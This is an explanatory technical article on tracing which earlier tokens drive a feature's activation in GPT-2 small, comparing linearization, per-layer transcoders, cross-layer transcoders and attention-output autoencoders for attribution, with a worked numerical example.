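# Tracing which earlier tokens drive a feature's activation in a transformer

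## The question, and the parts of a transformer it involves

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by breaking down its internal calculations. In language models, much of this work is about *features*, which are directions in the model's internal state that respond to recognisable patterns in text. A feature's *activation* is a number that measures how strongly it responds at a given position in the text. Tracing a feature means finding which parts of the model contributed to that number and which words of the text those contributions started from.

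*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. One feature in layer 8 (counting from 0) has an activation of 11.91 on the first semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The other texts that activate it most strongly also have a semicolon inside an academic citation. If the semicolon alone caused the activation, semicolons in ordinary prose should also be among the strongest examples, but the researchers found none. So something earlier in the text must matter. It could be the parenthesis, the surname, the year, or some combination. The task is to find out which of them contribute, how much, and by what route.

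### The parts

A language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2). In the citation above, the opening parenthesis is token 31, the surname is tokens 32 to 34, the comma is 35, the year is 36 and the semicolon is 37. The model turns each token into a vector called its *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

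That vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, the residual stream at a token is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position. A later layer can cancel part of this sum by adding its negative, but no layer overwrites the stream.

Each layer of GPT-2 adds to the stream twice, once from an attention layer and once from an MLP layer. The attention layer is the only place where information crosses from one token to another. It consists of several *attention heads* (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. The output of one head at token t is a weighted sum over the tokens s up to and including t:

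head output at t = Σₛ A(t,s) · W_OV xₛ

Here xₛ is the residual stream at token s. A(t,s) is the *attention weight*, the share of the head's attention that token t gives to token s. For each t, the shares add up to 1. W_OV is the *OV matrix*, which determines what information the head copies from the attended token. The *QK circuit* determines which tokens the head attends to. It computes a score for each pair of tokens from their residual streams, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the sum of the results) turns the scores into attention weights.

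The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each token position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a list of numbers, called *neurons*, that is typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream.

Before either kind of layer reads the stream, an operation called *LayerNorm* subtracts the vector's average, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

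Neurons look like the obvious candidates for features, but most of them make bad ones, because a typical neuron activates on many unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the usual explanation, *superposition*: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it smears each concept across many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo the smearing. It takes a vector x from inside the model, computes a long list of feature activations z, and rebuilds x from them:

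z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training penalises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a multiple of the sum of the activations, so the network tends to use only a few features at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an SAE that, on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", activates one feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports. Their own dictionaries have 32 features for every dimension of the model's vectors, or 24,576 per layer for GPT-2 small. The citation feature comes from a *transcoder*, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of rebuilding its own input.

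Unlike attention heads, which are part of the model's architecture, features are learned by a second network, with some error. Ameisen and colleagues themselves call the current methods an imperfect way of finding features, so a trace that relies on those features is imperfect too.

### What addition makes easy, and what gets in the way

The citation feature's activation is ReLU(f · x + b), where x is the residual stream at the semicolon just before the layer-8 MLP, f is the direction the feature reads, and b is a constant. While the feature is active the ReLU does nothing. And since x is a sum, its dot product with f is a sum as well:

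f · x = f · (embedding) + Σ f · (head outputs) + Σ f · (MLP outputs)

For this feature, the right-hand side has 117 terms: one for the embedding (with its position vector), 108 for the heads of attention layers 0 to 8, and eight for MLP layers 0 to 7. Each term is a number in the same units as the activation. Each component here has a definite contribution, and the contributions add up to the total, which is not true of neural networks in general.

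Credit is harder to assign one step further back. Suppose an MLP layer contributes 4 units. Its input was also a sum, but the layer applies a nonlinear function, so the credit can't be divided among the terms of that sum in the same way. Take a neuron that outputs its input minus 4 when that is positive, and zero otherwise. If one earlier component supplies 2 and another supplies 3, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either component makes the output 0, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one division of the credit over another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and mostly kept to models without MLP layers, while noting that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

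Attention is also nonlinear, because the attention weights come from a softmax and depend on the same residual streams. Given those weights, the copying is linear, since a head's output is a weighted sum of what it copies from each token. An earlier component can therefore matter in two ways, by supplying the information a head copies or by changing where the head attends. Raising the weight on one token also lowers it on the others. The standard workaround is to freeze the attention weights at their values for the given prompt and trace only the copied information.

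LayerNorm is a smaller problem. All of its steps are linear up to a constant shift except the division, which multiplies the whole vector by a single number. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate that number on the prompt by comparing the vector's length before and after LayerNorm, then treat it as fixed. The drawback, as Elhage and colleagues note, is that paths through different sets of layers are scaled by different factors, so their sizes are hard to compare.

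### Path expansion

Following credit back through several layers means following *computational paths*, chains of components that lead from a token's embedding (or from some intermediate feature) to the feature under study. The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues, who call it path expansion. They began with a transformer that has a single attention layer and no MLP. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, the model is a product:

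W_U · (1 + Σₕ headₕ) · W_E

The 1 stands for the residual stream, which carries the embedding past the attention layer unchanged. Multiplying out gives

W_U W_E + Σₕ W_U headₕ W_E

and every term is now one complete route from input to output. The first route goes straight from a token's embedding to the prediction, so the most it can express is which token tends to follow which. Each of the others passes through one head and brings in something from the tokens that head attends to. With two attention layers of 12 heads the product is (1 + 12)(1 + 12), or 169 routes: one direct, 24 through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads. (All of this holds with the attention weights frozen.)

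Elhage and colleagues tested whether the longer routes matter in a small two-layer model. They recorded its attention weights, then reran it with those weights fixed and the second layer cut off from the first layer's output, which removes exactly the 144 paired routes. This changed the model's predictions only slightly. They also guessed that paired routes would matter more in larger models, so the result is weak evidence for ignoring long paths in a 12-layer model.

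The same expansion works when the endpoint is a single MLP neuron in a one-layer model instead of the final prediction. The neuron's input splits into a part that comes directly from the current token and a part for each head. Each head's part shows how strongly any other token would drive the neuron if the head attended to it. Replacing the neuron with a feature gives the simplest version of the semicolon question.

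### Two kinds of path, two kinds of information

A *current-token path* stays at the token where the feature activates. A *contextual path* starts at an earlier token and reaches that token through attention. For the citation feature, a path from the semicolon's embedding through the layer-0 MLP at token 37 is a current-token path, and a path from the year to token 37 through an attention head is contextual. A current-token path can also pass through a head, because a head can attend to the token it writes to.

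A path may start at an intermediate feature instead of an embedding. For example, a layer-6 feature active on the semicolon can feed the layer-8 feature without leaving token 37, but the layer-6 feature may be active only because an attention head brought in information from an earlier token. We therefore have to trace the layer-6 feature too before we can tell whether the current token explains the activation.

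The other distinction is between two kinds of information a trace can provide. *Input-independent* information comes from the weights alone and is the same for every prompt. *Input-dependent* information requires running the model on a particular text. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment on one prompt in which a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to activate. From that prompt alone, we can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether on some prompts the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one isn't. Averaging over many prompts doesn't fix this, because the average doesn't show how important the connection was on any one of them.

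The model's weights have the opposite weakness, because a strong connection between two features contributes nothing on a prompt where the earlier feature is inactive. Weights reveal even less about a contextual path. The OV matrix shows what a head would copy from a year or a parenthesis, but the attention weight that determines how much it copies can be computed only for a specific prompt.

### Too many paths to list

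With the parts in place, one might hope to write down every path into the citation feature, compute its contribution and sort the list. The numbers rule this out. The feature sits behind nine attention layers and eight MLP layers. At each attention layer a path goes through one of 12 heads or skips the layer, which makes 13 options, and at each MLP layer it goes through or skips, which makes two:

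13⁹ × 2⁸ ≈ 2.7 trillion

A program that scored a million paths a second would need about a month to score the paths for one feature on one token. That counts only the components on each path, but each head can also read from any token up to the current one. Counting positions from 0, a path into token 37 has 38 starting points if it goes through one head, and 741 routes across the tokens if it goes through two. Splitting the MLP layers into features multiplies the total again, because Ameisen and colleagues find on the order of a hundred features active at each token in the models they study. Even when they record only the direct links between components, a short prompt can produce millions of links.

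The problem is manageable because most of these links contribute very little. Ameisen and colleagues report that a small part of the network of links typically accounts for most of the significant paths, which is a reason to search for the large contributions and ignore the rest.

The work follows a fairly natural order. The MLP layers have to be made traceable first, since paths can't otherwise be followed through them. A single step then divides one activation among the components that feed it directly, at the current token and at earlier ones. Removing the prompt-specific factors from the same formulas gives the connections contained in the weights alone. Repeating the single step backward produces whole paths, provided some rule drops most of the candidates. Any such rule can drop something that mattered, and freezing the attention weights leaves out one form of influence from the start,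 so the next task is to look for what the search missed. The trace then needs to be tested against the model itself. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a substitute that exactly matches the original model's activations and outputs, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms.

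## Choosing how to trace through MLP layers

### Why autoencoder features are hard to follow back

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has found an interpretable feature in the output of an MLP layer, and we want to know which parts of the layer's input caused it. Written out neuron by neuron, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σⱼ σ(uⱼ · x + cⱼ) vⱼ + constant

Neuron j reads a direction uⱼ from the input x, adds a constant cⱼ, applies the nonlinear function σ, and writes a direction vⱼ. If the feature reads a direction f from the output, its activation depends on

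f · MLP(x) = Σⱼ (f · vⱼ) σ(uⱼ · x + cⱼ) + constant

If only one neuron had a large f · vⱼ, its uⱼ would show directly what the feature responds to. But Dunefsky and colleagues point out that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so explaining one feature can mean tracking thousands of nonlinear functions of the same input.

Tracing a dense direction back through an attention head is no harder than tracing a sparse one, because with the attention weights frozen, the same matrix multiplication works for any direction. An MLP applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so no single matrix multiplication works for all inputs.

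*Causal patching* can still measure a link on one prompt by changing an earlier feature, rerunning the model and recording the effect on the later one, but the result holds only for that prompt. A trace through several MLP layers needs a simpler version of each layer, either a linear approximation or a sparse substitute.

### Linearizing the MLP

The same group's first attempt, in January 2024, was the linear approximation. They took the gradient of the feature with respect to the MLP's input, at one token of one prompt:

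g(x) = Σⱼ (f · vⱼ) σ′(uⱼ · x + cⱼ) uⱼ

Here σ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's current input. g is a direction in the residual stream, so its dot product with the output of each earlier component estimates that component's contribution. Computing g takes one backward pass and no new training, but the slopes depend on x, so every prompt gives a different g.

The researchers tested how much this matters on two small language models, GELU-1L and GELU-2L, which have one and two layers and 1,024 neurons per MLP (GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU). One test used a GELU-2L feature that responds to the quotation mark opening a value in a Python dictionary, as in {'name': 'John'}. They took 48 examples spread over the feature's activation range, computed the gradient at each, and compared the gradients in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical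 directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean similarity was 0.70 among the 24 highest-activating examples, 0.31 among the 24 lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. The gradients therefore agree fairly well where the feature is strongly active, and one could average them into a single direction, but that direction is nearly useless for prompts on which the feature is off.

Another test used a GELU-1L feature for the token 't, as in "doesn't". The researchers computed the feature's gradient on a strongly activating example. They added this gradient to the MLP's input at the last token of "The quick brown fox …" and recorded the feature's score before its bias and ReLU. They also compared the gradient at each of these last tokens with the gradient at "doesn't", once with LayerNorm frozen and once differentiating through it.

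| Last token | Score before | Score after | Gain | Cosine, LayerNorm frozen | Cosine, LayerNorm differentiated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Adding the same vector raises the score in every case, but the gain more than doubles from the first row to the last. The gain depends on how active the feature already was, whereas in a linear layer it would be the same every time.

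An injection test on the Python feature supported the same conclusion. The researchers added features of the first MLP layer to the residual stream one at a time and compared the change in the Python feature's score with the change the gradient predicted. The predictions were very good when the base prompt was `{'name': '` and the Python feature was already active. They failed when the prompt ended in "testing testing" and the feature was inactive.

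Even at an active prompt, a gradient describes only small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one. When the researchers scored every token in the vocabulary against the average gradient of the Python feature, unrelated tokens such as "VERY" ranked near the top. Moving the embedding gradually from the quotation mark towards "VERY" first raised the activation, as the gradient predicted, and then lowered it. The model never receives an embedding halfway between two tokens, so the initial rise has little meaning.

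These results are more encouraging than they look for explaining a strong activation on a given prompt, because the approximation works best when the activation is strong. It still isn't reliable in those cases. For the 't feature, attribution assigned almost no role to attention, but an ablation contradicted this. Errors should also grow along a path through several MLP layers, since each layer needs its own approximation.

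### What to do about LayerNorm

The last two columns of the table raise the question of whether to freeze LayerNorm's divisor at its value on the prompt or differentiate through it along with everything else. Every method in this section requires this choice.

Leaving aside the learned scale and the subtraction of the mean, LayerNorm divides x by its length |x|, up to a constant. If a feature reads direction f from the result, freezing the divisor gives the gradient f/|x|, which still points along f. Differentiating gives

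(f − (f · x̂) x̂) / |x|, where x̂ = x/|x|

The subtraction removes the part of f that lies along x, which can be the most important part, since a feature is often active because x points along f.

It also follows that this gradient's dot product with x is exactly zero. Since x is the sum of all earlier outputs, the contributions computed this way always add up to zero, however active the feature is. The same holds when an MLP follows, because doubling the whole residual stream leaves LayerNorm's output unchanged. The contributions therefore can't be shares of an activation of 11.91. They measure how sensitive the activation is to small changes in each component.

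This argues for freezing, and so do the cosines in the table, which are higher with LayerNorm frozen in every row. A comparison with ablation gave a less tidy result. For five features, the researchers set the embedding or the attention output to zero and checked how well attribution predicted the change:

- For a feature that responds to "is" after "it", differentiated attributions correlated strongly with the ablation results, and frozen ones failed completely.
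- For the 't feature, differentiating was also better.
- For a feature that responds to "is" in religious and political text, freezing was noticeably better on examples spread over the activation range.
- For the Python feature, freezing was somewhat better on the 200 top examples.
- For a feature that responds to an opening parenthesis followed by a quotation mark, the choice made little difference.

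A likely reason for the split is that zeroing a component also changes the length of the residual stream, which rescales everything else. Freezing necessarily leaves this effect out. The effect should be largest in tiny models, where one token's embedding makes up much of the stream.

The researchers recommended freezing anyway, and the transcoder methods do the same. It has a drawback there too. Ameisen and colleagues found that their substitute model often predicts the size of an intervention's effect badly, even when the direction is roughly right, and they suspect that the missing normalization is the cause.

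### Per-layer transcoders

A transcoder takes the place of the MLP layer for all inputs, where a gradient approximates it near one. It has the same general form as the layer it imitates, but it is wider and only a few of its features are active on any token:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), TC(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + constant

Feature i reads its *encoder vector* eᵢ from the MLP's input (after LayerNorm), and writes its *decoder vector* dᵢ, scaled by the activation zᵢ. Training minimises

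‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

This is the SAE objective with the MLP's output as the target. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

Now take a feature k in a later layer, with encoder vector e′ₖ. Its input contains the earlier MLP's output, which the transcoder approximates, so the MLP contributes about

e′ₖ · TC(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · e′ₖ) + constant

and the attribution of feature i is zᵢ × (dᵢ · e′ₖ). If the dot product is 0.4 and feature i has activation 3, it contributes 1.2 to feature k. On another prompt where its activation is 6, it contributes 2.4. The 0.4 never changes, because both vectors are fixed once training ends. (With LayerNorm frozen there is also a scaling constant for the prompt, which multiplies all of the contributions alike.)

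Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders for this factorization. Attribution between SAE features on either side of an MLP is also an activation times a connection strength, but that strength contains the slopes σ′, so it changes from prompt to prompt. In a transcoder, all the nonlinearity is inside zᵢ, which one can read off after running the model.

The next step back is to explain the value of zᵢ. While the feature is active, zᵢ is again a sum over earlier components plus a constant. In the earlier example, a neuron outputs its input minus 4 and receives inputs of 2 and 3. The method would credit the inputs with 2 and 3 and the constant with −4, which add up to the output of 1. Removing either input would still bring the output to 0, so attribution and ablation still disagree. The transcoder limits the problem of dividing credit through a nonlinearity to a small number of active features,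 most of which a person can interpret, but it doesn't solve the problem.

Transcoders only approximate the MLP layers they imitate. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Each training run used 60 million tokens of web text and took between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours on a single A100 GPU. To measure fidelity, they replaced one MLP layer's output with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. At a given sparsity, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. The comparison somewhat favors transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both.

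They also interpreted 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which type each one was. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. Of those, 16 SAE features but only 6 transcoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. If that holds up in larger samples, tracing earlier tokens matters for more transcoder features than SAE features.

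Replacing many MLP layers at once is harder than replacing one. Replacing all 12 in GPT-2 small raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23 nats, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by nearly half. With the first and last MLP layers left intact, the loss was 4.06 nats.

These figures overstate the problem for a trace, which runs the original model rather than the replaced one. The trace records the original model's residual streams and computes every transcoder's activations from them, so an error in layer 2 doesn't corrupt the input to layer 3. What the transcoders fail to reproduce becomes a missing share of the attribution. The layer-0 transcoder still deserves some suspicion, because it had a higher reconstruction error than the middle layers and many paths back to individual tokens end in its features.

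### Cross-layer and skip transcoders

Per-layer transcoders often produce long, repetitive paths. In many models the residual stream grows through the layers, so information written early becomes relatively weak unless later layers write it again. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from an 18-layer research model on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. If the transcoder for one of those layers lacks a Copenhagen feature, the trace can't continue.

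Their alternative is the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT). Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's output therefore adds up contributions from all features at or before that layer:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ (over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

where a^ℓ′ is the list of activations at layer ℓ′. All layers train together, on the sum of their reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty. An attribution is still an activation times a connection strength, except that the strength now adds up what the feature writes at every layer below the target.

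On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed the whole chain into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT with 10 million features and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders with the same number. They also report scores of 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders on the fraction of the prompt tokens' influence on the prediction that passes entirely through features rather than unexplained error. When the largest CLT replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLPs, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

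Skip transcoders make a smaller change. They keep one transcoder per layer and add a *skip connection*, a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output alongside the sparse features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) calls them a Pareto improvement in the trade-off between interpretability and damage to the model's performance, meaning that they improve one without worsening the other. A direction can be traced back through the new matrix exactly. But whatever passes through the matrix bypasses the interpretable features, so a skip transcoder can copy the MLP better while leaving part of the computation unexplained.

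### Whether the shorter paths are the model's own

A feature that can write to many layers can also skip steps that the model takes. Suppose concept A in layer 1 causes B in layer 2, which causes C in layer 3. A single cross-layer feature can read A and write the outputs of all three layers, so no feature for B or C has to activate. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If each output has length 1, one feature writing all three has a combined length of √3, about 1.73, while three separate features have a total length of 3. The penalty also levels off for large values, so the single feature's penalty is at most 58 percent of the total for the three.

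*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests for this in a small Boolean model whose true computation is known. The cross-layer transcoders matched the model's outputs but replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits, which left out the intermediate steps. Commonly used sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. In those cases, at least one explanation is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

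The Copenhagen example may be a real case. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the CLT version does not show this exchange, and that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the original model works this way.

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but they can misrepresent the computation inside one. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, gives a toy example of a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using one ReLU neuron for positive values and another for negative values. Suppose the training data often repeat one particular input with three nonzero coordinates. A transcoder that copies the neurons needs three active features on that input. The sparsity penalty instead favors a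 single feature that activates only on that input and writes the whole output. Both solutions produce the same output, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them.

A test on a known mechanism gave a mixed result. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a later year. Earlier work found neurons in the model that boost years above the given one and suppress years below it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT trained on the same model, with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active per token. Two of these features do not look much like the neurons. The one with the most influence on the answer 18 favoured large numbers but showed no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. The other was active only for starting years between 06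 and 14.

The per-layer features that Dunefsky and colleagues found in layer 10 for the same task do resemble them. Each feature activates most on the starting years for which it boosts later years and inhibits earlier ones. However, Dunefsky and colleagues chose the features whose activations varied most over 100 starting years, which favours features that depend on the year. Goodfire chose features only by their influence on the 1711 prompt, so the difference may come from the selection as much as from the transcoders.

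The most direct comparison so far shows no clear advantage for either cross-layer or per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and its substitute, then compared the effects in later layers. The directions of the effects matched about equally well for both designs. Per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their errors grew slightly faster over the following layers.

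### Which one to use

Per-layer transcoders are the sensible default for tracing which earlier tokens drive a feature. They take little compute to train, their connections have a fixed strength, and each step of a path corresponds to one layer of the model, so a chain such as surname to citation to semicolon can appear as separate steps. The paths are long, but merging seven Copenhagen features into one by hand is much easier than recovering steps that a CLT has removed.

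A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes more sense when the aim is an overview of a whole prompt, where missing features would break many of the longer chains. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a CLT with 2 million features on a 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on a 9-billion-parameter model. With equal training compute, they found CLTs comparable to per-layer transcoders or better, depending on the measure. Trained CLTs are already available for some models. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used one such set, Gemma Scope 2, on a finetuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. Those transcoders were trained on the original model, so anyone who traces features in a finetuned one should first measure the reconstruction error again.

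Linearization is still useful when no transcoder exists for the model, or when the feature belongs to an SAE on an MLP's output. It is quick, and it works best on prompts that activate the feature strongly and on paths that cross few MLP layers. It's best to treat its results as guesses and check them by ablation. The input to an SAE feature that reads the residual stream directly is already a sum, so it needs no linearization, and transcoders can handle the earlier MLP layers.

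When a conclusion depends on one intermediate step, it's worth tracing the prompt with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders if both are available. If the traces disagree about that step, it is the one to test on the original model. Agreement wouldn't prove that the model takes the step, since both kinds of transcoder are trained on similar objectives and could make the same mistake.

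## Splitting one activation between the current token and earlier ones

One step of tracing divides an active feature's activation among the components that wrote to the residual stream it reads. When transcoders replace the MLP layers, deriving this split takes only addition and dot products.

### Deriving the two formulas

Take a transcoder feature in layer L with encoder vector e′ and bias b′. Its value at token t, before the ReLU, is

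a = e′ · x + b′

where x is the residual stream at token t just before the MLP. As in the opening section, e′ · x is a sum with one term for the embedding, one for each earlier MLP layer and one for each head. The heads of layer L itself belong in the sum because attention in GPT-2 runs before the MLP of the same layer. In the Pythia models the two run in parallel on the same input, so those heads drop out.

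Replacing each earlier MLP output with its transcoder's output plus an error, and writing out each head's weighted sum over source tokens s, gives

a = e′ · (embedding) + Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · e′) + Σ A(t,s) (e′ · W_OV xₛ) + biases + errors

The sum over i covers all features of the earlier transcoders at token t, and the sum containing A(t,s) covers every head and every source token. Each earlier feature contributes zᵢ × (dᵢ · e′), its activation times its connection strength, as in the previous section.

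For the heads, Dunefsky and colleagues move the OV matrix to the other side of the dot product, which leaves the result unchanged. The contribution of token s through one head becomes

A(t,s) × (W_OVᵀ e′) · xₛ

The vector W_OVᵀ e′ is the *pullback* of the target feature through the head, which is the feature's direction mapped back to the space the head reads from. A source token contributes strongly if the head attends to it and its residual stream points along the pullback. Attention weights can't be negative, so the sign of the contribution is the sign of the dot product between the residual stream and the pullback. The pullback also behaves like a feature direction, so the same decomposition works on it when tracing a further step back.

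The formulas omit the scaling constants from frozen LayerNorm. A contribution from an earlier token is scaled twice, once at the source token before the attention head and once at token t before the MLP.

For the citation feature at token 37, there are 108 heads and 38 source tokens, or 4,104 combinations of head and token. The eight earlier transcoders have 196,608 features in total, but an inactive feature has z = 0 and contributes nothing. A computer can calculate all these terms almost instantly, unlike the trillions of complete paths.

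### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A prompt has five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, and the target feature has an activation of 3.0 on token 4.

| Source | Calculation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding of token 4 | | 0.6 |
| Feature A at token 4 | 2.0 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Head 1, reading token 2 | 0.7 × 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Head 1, reading token 3 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Head 2, reading token 1 | 0.5 × (−0.8) | −0.4 |
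| Bias | | −0.5 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

Feature A's contribution is its activation times its connection strength. For the heads, each token's contribution is its attention weight times its dot product with the pullback. The attention weights shown for head 1 add up to 0.9, and the only one shown for head 2 is 0.5. The rest of each head's attention goes to tokens whose dot product with the pullback is zero, which would be unusual in a real model.

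The current token contributes 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4, earlier tokens contribute 1.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.1, and the bias subtracts 0.5. If a head had read from token 4 itself, its contribution would count towards the current token. It's better to report these figures in units of activation than as percentages. The percentages would be 80 for the current token and 37 for earlier tokens, which add up to more than 100 because the bias is negative.

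Attention weights alone would be misleading. Head 2 gives half of its attention to token 1, but what it copies from there lowers the activation. Head 1 gives token 2 only 3.5 times as much attention as token 3, but token 2 contributes 14 times as much to the activation.

The terms add up to the value before the ReLU, so the method also works when a feature is off. With a bias of −4.0 instead of −0.5, the total would be −0.5 and the activation would be 0, but every other row would stay the same. One could decompose the citation feature's value on a semicolon in ordinary prose and compare the result with the decomposition for the citation to see which positive contributions are missing.

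The table doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the text. Feature A's activation of 2.0 may itself depend on earlier tokens, and editing one of them could also change the attention weights. So the traced feature might not activate without the earlier tokens, even though subtracting their contribution of 1.1 leaves 1.9.

### Contributions that come from no particular word

In a real trace, the single bias in the example would combine the target feature's encoder bias, the decoder bias of each earlier transcoder, and the biases of the attention layers. Dunefsky and colleagues treat bias vectors and token embeddings as endpoints, since no earlier component feeds into them.

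Each head's attention bias should have its own row, because it is easy to credit to the tokens by mistake. In GPT-2, each head adds a constant vector to the information it reads from every token. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this adds the same amount to the head's output wherever it attends. But a program that includes the constant in each token's value will divide it among the tokens according to their attention weights. Suppose head 1's constant were worth 0.3 units. Token 2 has a weight of 0.7, so it would receive 0.21 of them and appear to contribute 1.61 instead of 1.4. The total would be correct, but the extra 0.21 would not come from token 2's content.

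Splitting the embedding row is also useful. Taking separate dot products of e′ with the token's vector and its position vector shows whether the feature responds to the token's identity or its position.

The first token also needs its own row. Researchers usually start a GPT-2 prompt with a marker that separates documents, and many heads attend to that marker when no other token is relevant. No tokens come before the marker, so its residual stream is the same on every such prompt. Its contribution through a given head is therefore a constant times the attention weight, apart from the LayerNorm scaling at the current token. Changes in that contribution reflect where the head attends and contain no information copied from the text. Counting the marker as an ordinary earlier token could make the context seem to matter when it doesn't.

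Leaving out the first token may partly explain why attribution and ablation disagreed about the 't feature in the linearization experiments. On one example, the attribution assigned only 0.34 units to attention, but it excluded the first token and the attention bias. The ablation changed the activation by 1.12, and it replaced the first token's contribution as well as the others. The researchers themselves suggested nonlinear effects in the MLP as a possible cause.

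The last row is transcoder error. If it is large, the features don't explain much of the activation. The rows and biases should add up to the feature's value before the ReLU, apart from rounding error. A larger gap usually means that the code has omitted a bias or mishandled LayerNorm. A match confirms the arithmetic, but the model may still not use these features.

### Attribution in attention-output autoencoders

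The split between heads and source tokens is simplest for features of the attention layer itself. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end and taken before the layer's final matrix maps them back to the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads outputs 64 numbers, so the joined vector has 768.

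Because each head occupies its own part of the vector, a feature's encoder vector w also splits into one piece per head. If zⱼ is the output of head j and wⱼ is the matching piece of w, the feature's value before its bias and ReLU is

w · z = Σⱼ wⱼ · zⱼ

Each zⱼ is a weighted sum of *value vectors*, which hold the information the head can copy from each token. So the contribution of source token s through head j is

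Aⱼ(t,s) × (wⱼ · vⱼ(s))

Kissane and colleagues call this method *direct feature attribution*. Summing the contributions over all source tokens gives an attribution for each head, and summing over all heads gives one for each source position. The formula closely resembles the one for transcoder features, but it has no terms for the embedding or earlier MLP layers at the current token, so the current token can contribute directly only if a head attends to it.

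One example is a feature in the second layer of GELU-2L, the two-layer model from the linearization experiments. It activates on a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text. If a passage mentions a blackboard and later repeats "black", the feature activates on the second "black" and raises the probability of "board" as the next token.

The researchers computed the attribution over 10 million tokens. A single induction head explained 94 percent of the variance in the feature's value. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. When the researchers split the value by source position instead, earlier "board" tokens explained most of the variance. Among activations above 5, those tokens explained more than 99.9 percent of the variance.

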